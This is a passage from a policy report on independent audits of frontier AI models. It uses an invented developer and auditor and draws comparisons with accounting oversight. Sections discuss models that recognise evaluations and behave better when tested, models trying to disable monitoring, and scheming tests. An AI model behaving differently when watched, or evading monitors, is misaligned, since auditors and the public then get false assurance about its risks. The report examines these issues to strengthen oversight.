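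A fund outside the government would be another way to reduce political pressure. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent nonprofit run a common fund, with advice from industry and civil society. An independent manager would also help with the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool money. The plan cites the AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute initially ran, as a precedent. Assessors would need good security and a record of attacking models to find weaknesses. Such a fund could start without Congress, but it could not make Halden contribute or admit assessors.

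### An approved list or public money

The simplest alternative is to let each company choose from a list of approved auditors, as the FRONTIER Act would. The company can pick a specialist who suits its technology, and the authority doesn't have to judge which of several good firms is the best match. Companies that choose their own auditors don't always choose lenient ones. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November without an official list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered them credible partners doing valuable work.

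He also pointed out that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, which are weaker than Altman's promise. A company that chooses its auditors can choose excellent ones and still limit what they see. OpenAI also made its choice after a serious incident, while journalists and politicians were watching closely. An approved list also has to work in years with less scrutiny and for companies that attract less attention.

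With full public funding, the government would assign auditors and pay them from taxes. Developers could not threaten to withhold money, and small new developers would not have to pay for audits. But Congress would decide the budget every year, and CAISI's small appropriation suggests that it might not provide enough. Taxpayers would also be paying to check the products of some of the richest companies in the world. A compulsory government levy on those companies, reserved for audits, would partly avoid both problems.

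| Conflict | Company chooses from an approved list | Clearinghouse pools fees and assigns auditors | Government pays and assigns auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing the client | Remains | Small if companies can't leave | Very small |
| Consulting for the client | Needs a separate ban | Needs a separate ban | Needs a separate ban |
| Jobs, funders and personal ties | The company may overlook them | The clearinghouse can screen for them | Officials can screen for them |
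| Dependence on model access | Remains | Smaller if members must admit any assigned auditor | Remains without a legal right of access |
| Political pressure | Lowest | Moderate, less with a public lottery | Highest |

A clearinghouse with a compulsory levy looks like the best of these options where there are enough auditors. In cyber, which may soon have a reasonable number, the clearinghouse could choose one firm at random for a single three-year term and let Halden object only on specific grounds, such as the firm's ties to a rival. The firm would accept no other work from Halden during the term or for a couple of years after it, and its staff would disclose job talks as soon as they began.

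The same rules would be too strict for audits of loss-of-control risk, because they might disqualify everyone. For those audits, the clearinghouse could borrow the heart specialists' rule. A former Halden engineer could help Northgate design the tests and interpret the results, while colleagues without such ties decided the report's conclusions. This is less reassuring than a fully independent team, but the clearinghouse could publish the engineer's tie and who decided the conclusions, and it could still use the people who understand the models best.

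## Testing a model: access, timing and security

Once the clearinghouse has assigned Northgate to Halden, Northgate must check whether Halden's statements about Halden-4 are true. How much it can learn depends on which models, records and people Halden gives it access to, and for how long. No US federal law specifies the steps of such an audit. The audit described here is invented, but it roughly follows the process Brundage and colleagues propose, and METR and others have already tried many of its parts.

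### A fifteen-week audit

Halden receives notice about four months before it hopes to release Halden-4.

| Weeks | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Agree the claims to check | Northgate drafts them and Halden comments |
| 3–4 | Hand over the model and records | Halden |
| 5–9 | Run the tests | Northgate, with CAISI running the classified ones |
| 7–10 | Interview staff | Northgate |
| 8–11 | Check the safeguards | Northgate attacks them and Halden's engineers answer questions |
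| 12–14 | Resolve disputes | Northgate and Halden, with a mediator if they get stuck |
| 15 | Sign the opinion | Northgate's lead auditor |

Brundage and colleagues expect an audit of this depth to take months at least, so fifteen weeks is plausible, if a little quick. CAISI takes part only if Halden has signed a voluntary testing agreement with it.

### Claims and records

Halden has promised not to release a model capable of serious cyberattacks until safeguards block them. Northgate turns this into four claims that it can check:

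1. Halden measured Halden-4's hacking ability properly.
2. The safeguards block serious attacks.
3. Halden tested the version that it is going to release.
4. The right people approved the release after they had seen the results.

Northgate also records which tests it will run and what result would count as a failure. This practice, which scientists call pre-registration, stops either side from choosing the criteria after seeing the scores. Brundage and colleagues recommend it, but they also want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry if they find something unexpected. Halden may resist that because a fixed scope is cheaper and less likely to embarrass it.

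Claims about loss of control are much harder to write down. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make structured claims about this risk that anyone could confirm or refute. They publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Northgate therefore has good reason not to sign an opinion that Halden-4 is "under control". It could still check a narrower claim, such as that no model has tried to disable Halden's monitoring during internal use, although the logs could refute that claim more easily than prove it.

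In weeks 3 and 4, Halden hands over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, and a version with the safeguards off. It also supplies the model's written reasoning, test logs, incident reports and records of who decided what. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The draft internal review is especially useful to ask for because it shows an auditor which objections the company's staff raised.

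Northgate should also ask for a list of every model Halden is running. A company may have research versions, customised versions and internal tools with wider permissions than its public product, and an auditor's conclusions about the flagship may not apply to them. Halden also loses nothing by refusing to hand something over unless refusal has a consequence. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about whatever was withheld, as financial auditors may.

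### Tests, interviews and safeguards

Northgate starts by rerunning a sample of Halden's own tests. Halden-4 had completed 22 of 40 hacking tasks, which was too few tasks to show whether its true success rate was above the framework's limit of 50%. Northgate therefore adds 160 tasks from its private collection. Halden-4 completes 116 of the 200, or 58%, and the margin of error is now

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200) ≈ 0.07

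The true rate is probably between 51% and 65%, so Halden-4 is over the limit and its release depends on the safeguards.

Halden must not see, keep or train on these tasks, or Northgate will have to write new ones for the next audit. Northgate can also put distinctive strings of text in the tasks, which would later reveal whether a model had been trained on them. Testing only for the component skills of a behavior is a risky short cut. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a 2025 note reporting that Apollo's tests for the component skills of scheming had limited power to predict the results of its fuller scheming tests.

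The interviews begin in week 7, when Northgate knows enough to ask good questions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. That is an exaggeration, but while Northgate could learn from a log that a filter was on all month, only an engineer would think to mention that anyone with a staff account can switch it off. Northgate should talk to people in the safety, security, policy and product teams without their managers in the room.

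Northgate then attacks the version of Halden-4 that customers will get. Suppose 6 of 300 attempts to obtain working attack code succeed, or 2%. That sounds low, but a real attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

So the safeguards also depend on whether Halden notices the attacker. If it closes an account after five suspicious requests, the chance falls to about 10% per account, and Northgate has to find out how easily someone could open another. METR has reported that outside testing found gaps in a company's monitoring, so Northgate shouldn't take Halden's word that its monitoring works.

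### Disputes and the signed opinion

In week 12 Halden receives a draft. It can correct factual errors and offer evidence that Northgate missed, but it can't rewrite the conclusions. Halden might object that two of the six successful attacks produced only code that was already public. Northgate checks, agrees about one, and records Halden's objection to the other along with its own reply. If they still disagree, a mediator settles the dispute quickly so that Halden can't use it to delay the report.

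METR has a good way of showing what changed during such discussions. For the February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that anticipated revisions to Anthropic's report, both with an appendix on the differences between them. Readers can see whether METR changed its mind and judge whether it had good reason to. A network could require this of every auditor at almost no cost.

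In week 15, the lead auditor signs an opinion that gives the scope, exclusions, conclusions and the reasons for them. It might state that the Halden-4 version of 3 March exceeds Halden's limit for hacking ability, that its safeguards stop most single attempts but not a persistent attacker, and that Northgate did not examine biology. It should also state how confident Northgate is in these conclusions.

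### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion. The levels don't rate the company's safety, so an auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time | Access | Kind of conclusion | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Already |
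| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals, safety documents, sample logs and staff across several teams | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, and internal messages about safety | The company has done no hidden training above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
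| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

The levels differ mainly in what the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements at face value, so it can catch an obvious failure but not deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, it relies mostly on evidence it gathers itself and checks that the model it is auditing is the one customers get. It still assumes that the parts it sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it. Northgate's audit of Halden would be at AAL-2.

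An AAL-3 auditor can examine anything in the company, watches major decisions as they happen, and must be funded by someone other than that company. A sophisticated fraud that tampered with the monitoring equipment could still fool the auditor. AAL-4 is meant to withstand well-funded, determined cheating. Its methods include bounties for whistleblowers and destructive testing of sample chips. The paper suggests that AAL-4 could one day be used to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

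The paper treats AAL-1 as the minimum for any frontier AI and calls for the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. Its 2027 dates for those two levels now look optimistic. AAL-3 requires continuous access to internal messages about safety, and the outsiders who began working inside OpenAI in late 2026 didn't have that access.

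### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR staff would work inside the company. Six of them received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic describes their access as employee-like and says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they supervise. That comparison slightly overstates METR's position, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

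Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its own risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic can still require some redactions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reserved the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company reserving such a right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

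Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's October assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR had the right to disclose that it had done so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. That makes the loss worse, because outside experts might have read it differently.

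Redaction mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a one-month pilot on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted. The difference may come from the subject, since details of how a company speeds up its research are very useful to a competitor, while a description of an agent misbehaving usually isn't. If so, the public will learn least about the pace of AI development, which Amodei wanted outside evaluators to help verify.

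### OpenAI's four agreements

A month later, OpenAI signed up four organisations, each for a separate piece of work. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | Size or length | Subject | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Risks from Anthropic's models | No veto, but some redactions |
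| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Redactions, and restrictions on using what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Redactions and possible delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions, and nothing about models used only internally |
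| Goodfire at OpenAI | An ongoing collaboration | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, give METR some freedom within its narrow subject. METR can set its own priorities and devise its own experiments on the training run, including a search for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. Goodfire's work is harder to count as outside assessment, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work.

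Transluce's terms with OpenAI are unusually clear because they are published. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can use a handful of models, read the models' raw reasoning and review selected tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and desk space. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

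The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models is the most worrying term. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and if it finds something alarming, it will tell the board committee but can't tell the public. OpenAI has no general veto over the report, but the ban has the same effect as a veto for these models.

Apollo Research faces a different restriction, which bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the pilot. The restriction is a reasonable way to protect OpenAI from office gossip, but it may also keep Apollo from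 publishing the most useful kind of interview, in which someone describes a problem that nobody wrote down.

Reaching employees is difficult. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

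Internal messages are valuable because staff wrote them before they knew an auditor might be interested. But if staff expect an outsider to read everything, they may discuss awkward subjects by phone instead. A sensible compromise would let the auditor search the channels about a particular release or incident, but read private messages only if there was evidence of concealment.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such delays are normal in computer security, where early publication can help attackers. A delay makes less sense for a finding that a manager ignored the release rules, because no attacker could use it. A network could allow a delay of perhaps 30 days for exploitable weaknesses and none for other findings.

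Anthropic's arrangement is the broader of the two, but employee-like access may make auditors less independent. Edwards called embedding auditors alongside staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo pointed out that it is hard to criticise people you go drinking with. Fixed terms would help, and so would having someone at METR who never visits Anthropic read the drafts.

### Short visits

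An auditor can easily miss problems that occur only now and then. If a serious monitoring failure happens at Halden once every twelve weeks on average, at random times, the chance that at least one happens during a visit of *t* weeks is

1 − e^(−t/12)

That is about 39% for a six-week visit and 71% for fifteen weeks. Old records make up for some of this, and Transluce will be able to read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. But this depends on Halden having kept the right records, and a monitoring failure may leave no record.

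### Models that recognise a test

Longer access doesn't help if the model behaves differently during tests. Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. It found in August 2026 that the models were a little more cautious with supposed AI lab employees, and reasoned at greater length and more critically. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this, so an auditor can't rule out such recognition by reading it.

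Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use 83% of the time. The human baseline was 0.92. Those models are now well over a year old, and current ones are probably better at recognising tests.

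Recognising a test is harmless unless the model also changes its behavior. Suppose Halden-4 does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of real sessions, but recognises a fraction *r* of test sessions and always behaves well in those. The auditor will then see a failure rate of

p × (1 − r)

If the true failure rate *p* is 1 in 500, Northgate has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,500 test sessions. If Halden-4 recognises 90% of the tests and avoids failing in them, the visible rate falls to 1 in 5,000 and the chance of seeing a failure falls to 26%. Northgate would then most likely see no failures and report that the rate is probably below 1 in 500, when it is 1 in 500.

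Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed, which in practice means reading real sessions. Steinhardt objects that this doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, so Northgate should read real sessions and also run tests in advance. It could also build tests from real sessions, keeping the original files and typing mistakes, and look inside the model for signs that it has detected a test. None of these methods is reliable yet. Steinhardt said of the problem, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." If Halden-4 never misbehaves under test, the audit opinion should therefore be limited to its behaviour under test.

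### Changes after the audit and use before release

Halden can make an accurate audit opinion out of date without changing the model, for example by connecting Halden-4 to a new tool, loosening a filter, or sending some customers' requests to a cheaper model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. They would review each release or serious incident as it happened, and use automatic monitoring for settings that can change daily.

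Someone still has to decide which changes matter, because Halden would never have a valid opinion if every small adjustment cancelled it. Northgate could list the important settings in its opinion, such as which tools the model can use and how strict the filters are, and rerun a short set of tests when Halden changes any of them.

The audit can also come too late. Halden's engineers may have been using Halden-4 for weeks before Northgate arrived, giving it access to the company's code and running it with fewer safeguards than customers get. A model that is good at hacking can do damage inside the company without any public release. METR argued in January 2025 that this makes testing before deployment an inadequate way to manage AI risk.

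Companies already let outsiders test models fairly early. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. But these tests are still scheduled around a release date. It would be better to schedule the audit around the date Halden first gives a new model to its staff, with a short test for the worst dangers before that date and the full audit after it. Halden would have to give notice months earlier than it would like, and Northgate would test some models that never became products.

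### Protecting trade secrets and model weights

Northgate will learn things that are valuable to Halden's rivals. To protect this information, its staff can work on Halden's premises and devices, and it can restrict the most sensitive documents to two or three people who do no work for other developers. Companies use similar "clean teams" when they inspect each other before a merger.

METR (2026) describes sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. New staff practise answering awkward questions. METR also warns them about less obvious slips, such as leaving a revealing calendar entry on a meeting-room screen, or telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a model, which could help them work out by elimination which models it does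 have.

Under the policy, staff also must not use non-public information to comment on AI companies, and should avoid sweeping statements about them outside official communications. Confidentiality requires something like this, but it often leaves some of the people who know most about these companies less free than others to discuss them.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, others systematically probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an opening it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

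A leak of model weights would be far worse than a leak of documents, because a thief could run the model without any of Halden's filters. The weights are also easy to carry, since a trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Northgate should almost never need its own copy, because it can run its test programs on Halden's computers and take away only the results.

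But Halden could then watch the tests. One answer is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that hides data even from the machine's owner. Halden puts in the model, Northgate puts in the questions, and neither can read what the other supplied. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that no customer uses. Until it works for large models, Northgate will mostly have to rely on a contract that forbids Halden to watch the tests, and on inspecting the access logs.

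### Tests that only the government can run

A private auditor can do most of this work, including most hacking tests and a good deal of biology. A few tests need information that only the government has:

- Whether the model gives correct help with a nuclear weapon. US law treats weapon design information as classified whoever produces it, so even the model's answer could be a secret.
- Whether its advice on biological or chemical weapons would fix problems that are known only from classified programmes.
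- How it performs on the NSA's classified cyber benchmarks, or against software flaws that the government has not made public.
- Whether a foreign intelligence service is already trying to steal the weights, which affects how strong Halden's security has to be.

In the invented audit, Halden delivers the version without safeguards to a classified facility in week 5. CAISI coordinates three weeks of tests with weapons specialists from other agencies. They then write a classified report and a one-page public statement that gives the model version, the test dates, the subjects tested, and whether the model crossed an agreed limit.

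Northgate needs at least one person with a security clearance to read the classified report and confirm that the public page is a fair summary. Northgate's opinion should state which conclusions rest on the government's tests. Brundage and colleagues expect clearances and government involvement to become necessary at AAL-4, but both are useful much earlier for weapons questions. Halden needs cleared staff too, because an engineer who learns only that the model failed a secret test has little idea what to fix.

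## Supervising auditors and acting on their reports

After Northgate signs its opinion on Halden-4, someone must judge whether Northgate did the work properly, and someone must make Halden respond to the opinion. No US authority does either job for frontier AI. Accounting and aviation offer useful US precedents. In accounting, a public board inspects the firms that audit company accounts, apparently with some success. In aviation, the regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on a new aircraft, and knew too little about a system that proved deadly.

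### Five ways to check an auditor

Suppose a government licensing office supervises Northgate. It could check Northgate's work in five ways.

| Tool | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the audit file | Conclusions without enough evidence behind them | Problems the auditor never looked for |
| Repeating a sample of tests | Invented or careless measurements | Poor judgement about safeguards or governance |
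| Giving two auditors the same model | Leniency, and faults that only one of them noticed | Blind spots that both share |
| Reviewing the audit after an incident | Mistakes that led to harm | Mistakes that have done no harm yet |
| Publishing deficiency rates | Firms that are persistently worse than others | Differences between firms with few audits |

An inspector can judge a file only if Northgate recorded its evidence during the audit. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, considers the FRONTIER Act a step forward but warns that oversight begins too late without such records. Repeating a sample of tests exposed false pollution readings in Gujarat. The same method would work at Halden only if the company had kept the exact version of the model that Northgate tested.

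Two auditors who work separately also give a rough estimate of what both of them missed. If one finds *a* faults, the other finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

a × b / m

If one auditor finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same, the estimated total is 15. The auditors have found 14 between them, so they have probably missed about one. If only 4 are the same, the estimate rises to 30, of which they have found 18. The method assumes that the auditors work independently. If both learned the job at the same company and use the same tests, they will find the same faults, and the large overlap will be falsely reassuring. Double audits are expensive, so a supervisor might order them for only a few releases.

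Reviews after an incident are vulnerable to hindsight bias, because a warning looks obvious to anyone who knows what happened next. To reduce this bias, the supervisor could give the audit file to a second team without telling them what went wrong. The supervisor would also need access to the audit while lawsuits are under way. Under the US Code (2019), inspectors of accounting firms may review an audit that is the subject of litigation, and an AI law should include the same power.

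### Why a clean record proves little

A poor auditor can go years without an obvious failure. Suppose 5% of audited releases have a serious hidden fault, and a good auditor finds 90% of these faults while a poor one finds 30%. An auditor who approved every release without looking would still be right 95% of the time.

Not every missed fault causes an incident. If one in five does, the chance that a single audit ends in a visible failure is

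good auditor: 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001

poor auditor: 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.007

After 20 audits, the good auditor has a 98% chance of a spotless record (0.999²⁰) and the poor one has an 87% chance (0.993²⁰). If Northgate's 20 audits were all clean, a supervisor who began by thinking it equally likely to be good or poor should put the chance that it is good at 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.87), or about 53%, only slightly above the initial 50%. A poor auditor would have to complete about 427 audits before its chance of a spotless record fell to 5%, which would take more than a century at four audits a year.

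Inspectors can learn more about an auditor's quality by reviewing its files than by waiting for disasters, because weak evidence is much more common than disaster. Suppose 40% of a poor auditor's conclusions lack enough support, compared with 10% of a good auditor's. If inspectors check 20 conclusions from each, they have a 98% chance of finding at least four weak ones from the poor auditor and a 13% chance from the good one.

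In accounting, too, weak audits rarely lead to visible failures. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), only one of the 312 audits that government inspectors reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 39 of the 312. The Center, which represents auditors, uses the restatement figure to argue that a deficient audit rarely means the accounts were wrong. That is fair, but a supervisor who relied on restatements to identify weak audits would have had only one case to learn from, rather than about 39.

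### How the PCAOB inspects accounting firms

Those inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals. Until then, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed too. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Demetrios Logothetis recalled reports that Andersen's local offices had become too independent and its partners had strong financial incentives of their own. Even when people there knew the right accounting answer, the firm did not reliably insist on it. A supervisor of AI auditors should therefore find out who inside Northgate can overrule the person who found the problem.

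The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describe how an inspection works. Inspectors make yearly visits to firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and visit most others at least once every three years. They choose some audits at random and others because the risk looks high, and the firm has no say in the choice. They read the working papers and interview the audit team. If they still see a problem after discussing it with the firm, they put it in writing and the firm can reply.

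The public part of the report covers deficient audits and identifies the audited companies only by letter. The board keeps its criticism of a firm's quality control (the firm's procedures for keeping audits up to standard) private if the firm fixes the problem to the board's satisfaction within 12 months, which gives firms a strong reason to fix it. Inspectors are seriously limited because they can see the auditor's file and the client's public statements but have no access to the client's books or managers. A supervisor of AI auditors could do better if the law let it examine the model.

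Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate more on firms' quality control and use individual files to check whether it works in practice, because he says the PCAOB now draws conclusions about a whole firm from a sample that isn't statistically representative. But in the PCAOB's *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, an official hesitated to abandon the current approach to file reviews because those reviews may have done the most to improve audits. The PCAOB has also proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, as Corso (2026) reported in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Relying more on firms' quality control while removing an outside check on it would be risky.

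### A suspiciously large improvement

The most widely used result of an inspection is the share of audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the figures for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
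| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the first four firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 20% to 8% in one year. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, is sceptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He calculates that the improvement had a 1 in 14,000 chance of happening by luck, and that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14–17%.

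Kramer suspects that the regulator became more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. A firm can ask the board to change a draft finding, then ask the SEC to review the final one, and the law keeps both requests secret. The board dated the four reports over nine weeks, whereas it had dated the previous year's four on the same day. The spread might mean that some firms had contested their findings. Kramer admits that this is speculation.

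His calculation rules out luck only if inspectors chose similar audits in both years, and they choose largely by risk. An 8% rate is also less surprising given that the Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, before it rose to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). But it is a problem that outsiders can't tell whether the audits or the inspections changed. A network for AI could avoid some of this uncertainty by reporting results from randomly chosen audits separately and publishing how many draft findings it dropped after a firm objected.

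Audits can be much worse outside the biggest firms. The PCAOB found a 39% deficiency rate across all the firms it inspected in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms*. The 2025 rate for audits of brokerages was 66%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Accounting firms still have these problems after more than two decades of inspections, so a new AI supervisor should expect to find many weak audits at first.

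### Who controls the supervisor's money and penalties

Public companies and brokers pay most of the PCAOB's costs through an annual fee, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*. The PCAOB therefore doesn't need an annual appropriation from Congress, but the SEC must approve its budget. CFO Dive reported that the SEC approved $362 million for 2026, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52%. The PCAOB has approved a further reduction to $350 million for 2027.

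The PCAOB was also nearly abolished. In May 2025 the House voted 215–214 for a bill that would have moved its work to the SEC. The Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* reports that the Senate parliamentarian found the provision ineligible for a budget bill, so it would have needed 60 votes. A compulsory levy would protect an AI supervisor from some political pressure, but not from pressure by whoever appoints its board and approves its budget.

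The PCAOB's power to punish firms is also in doubt. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties. Ryan (2026) argues that the ruling should also bind private bodies with government powers, including the PCAOB. Bloomberg Government's *Audit Watchdog’s Future at Risk After Supreme Court’s SEC Ruling* (2024) points out that the PCAOB cannot bring cases in federal court. An accountant is also challenging the PCAOB's funding, appointments and disciplinary system, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). The June appeal ruling in that case decided only that the accountant couldn't sue anonymously.

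Suspensions look legally safer than fines. DLA Piper's *SEC industry bars post-Jarkesy* (2026) describes a January ruling that let the SEC keep using its own proceedings to bar people from an industry. This was one federal trial judge's decision, but it suggests a sensible design for AI. The licensing office could suspend or revoke licences itself, subject to appeal, and ask a federal court to impose fines.

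The supervising agency would also need penalties milder than revocation, since revoking one of only five licences would remove a fifth of the auditors. It could suspend Northgate only from cyber audits, or require a second firm to countersign its reports. Fines suit carelessness that saved the auditor money, such as charging for tests that nobody ran, while revocation suits concealment or poor work that continues after a warning.

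Two of the PCAOB's practices would work badly for supervising AI auditors. By law, it keeps investigations and disciplinary cases secret until they end, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. Several generations of AI models could come out while a case against Northgate stayed secret. The PCAOB also plans to focus enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026). An AI supervisor is supposed to prevent damage, so it would need to act before any could be demonstrated.

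### Where the comparison with accounting fails

Accounting has settled standards. If a company records next year's sales as this year's, an inspector can cite the rule it broke and fault the auditor for missing the error. No comparable rule specifies how many attacks Northgate should try before it calls a safeguard adequate. If Northgate tried 300 and an inspector would have tried 3,000, that may be a deficiency in the audit or a difference of opinion.

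A supervisor could start by marking Northgate down only for clear failures, such as testing the wrong version, ignoring its own plan or stating a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support. The supervisor could publish disagreements about method without calling them deficiencies. If the same disagreement kept coming up, the supervisor could write a standard to settle it.

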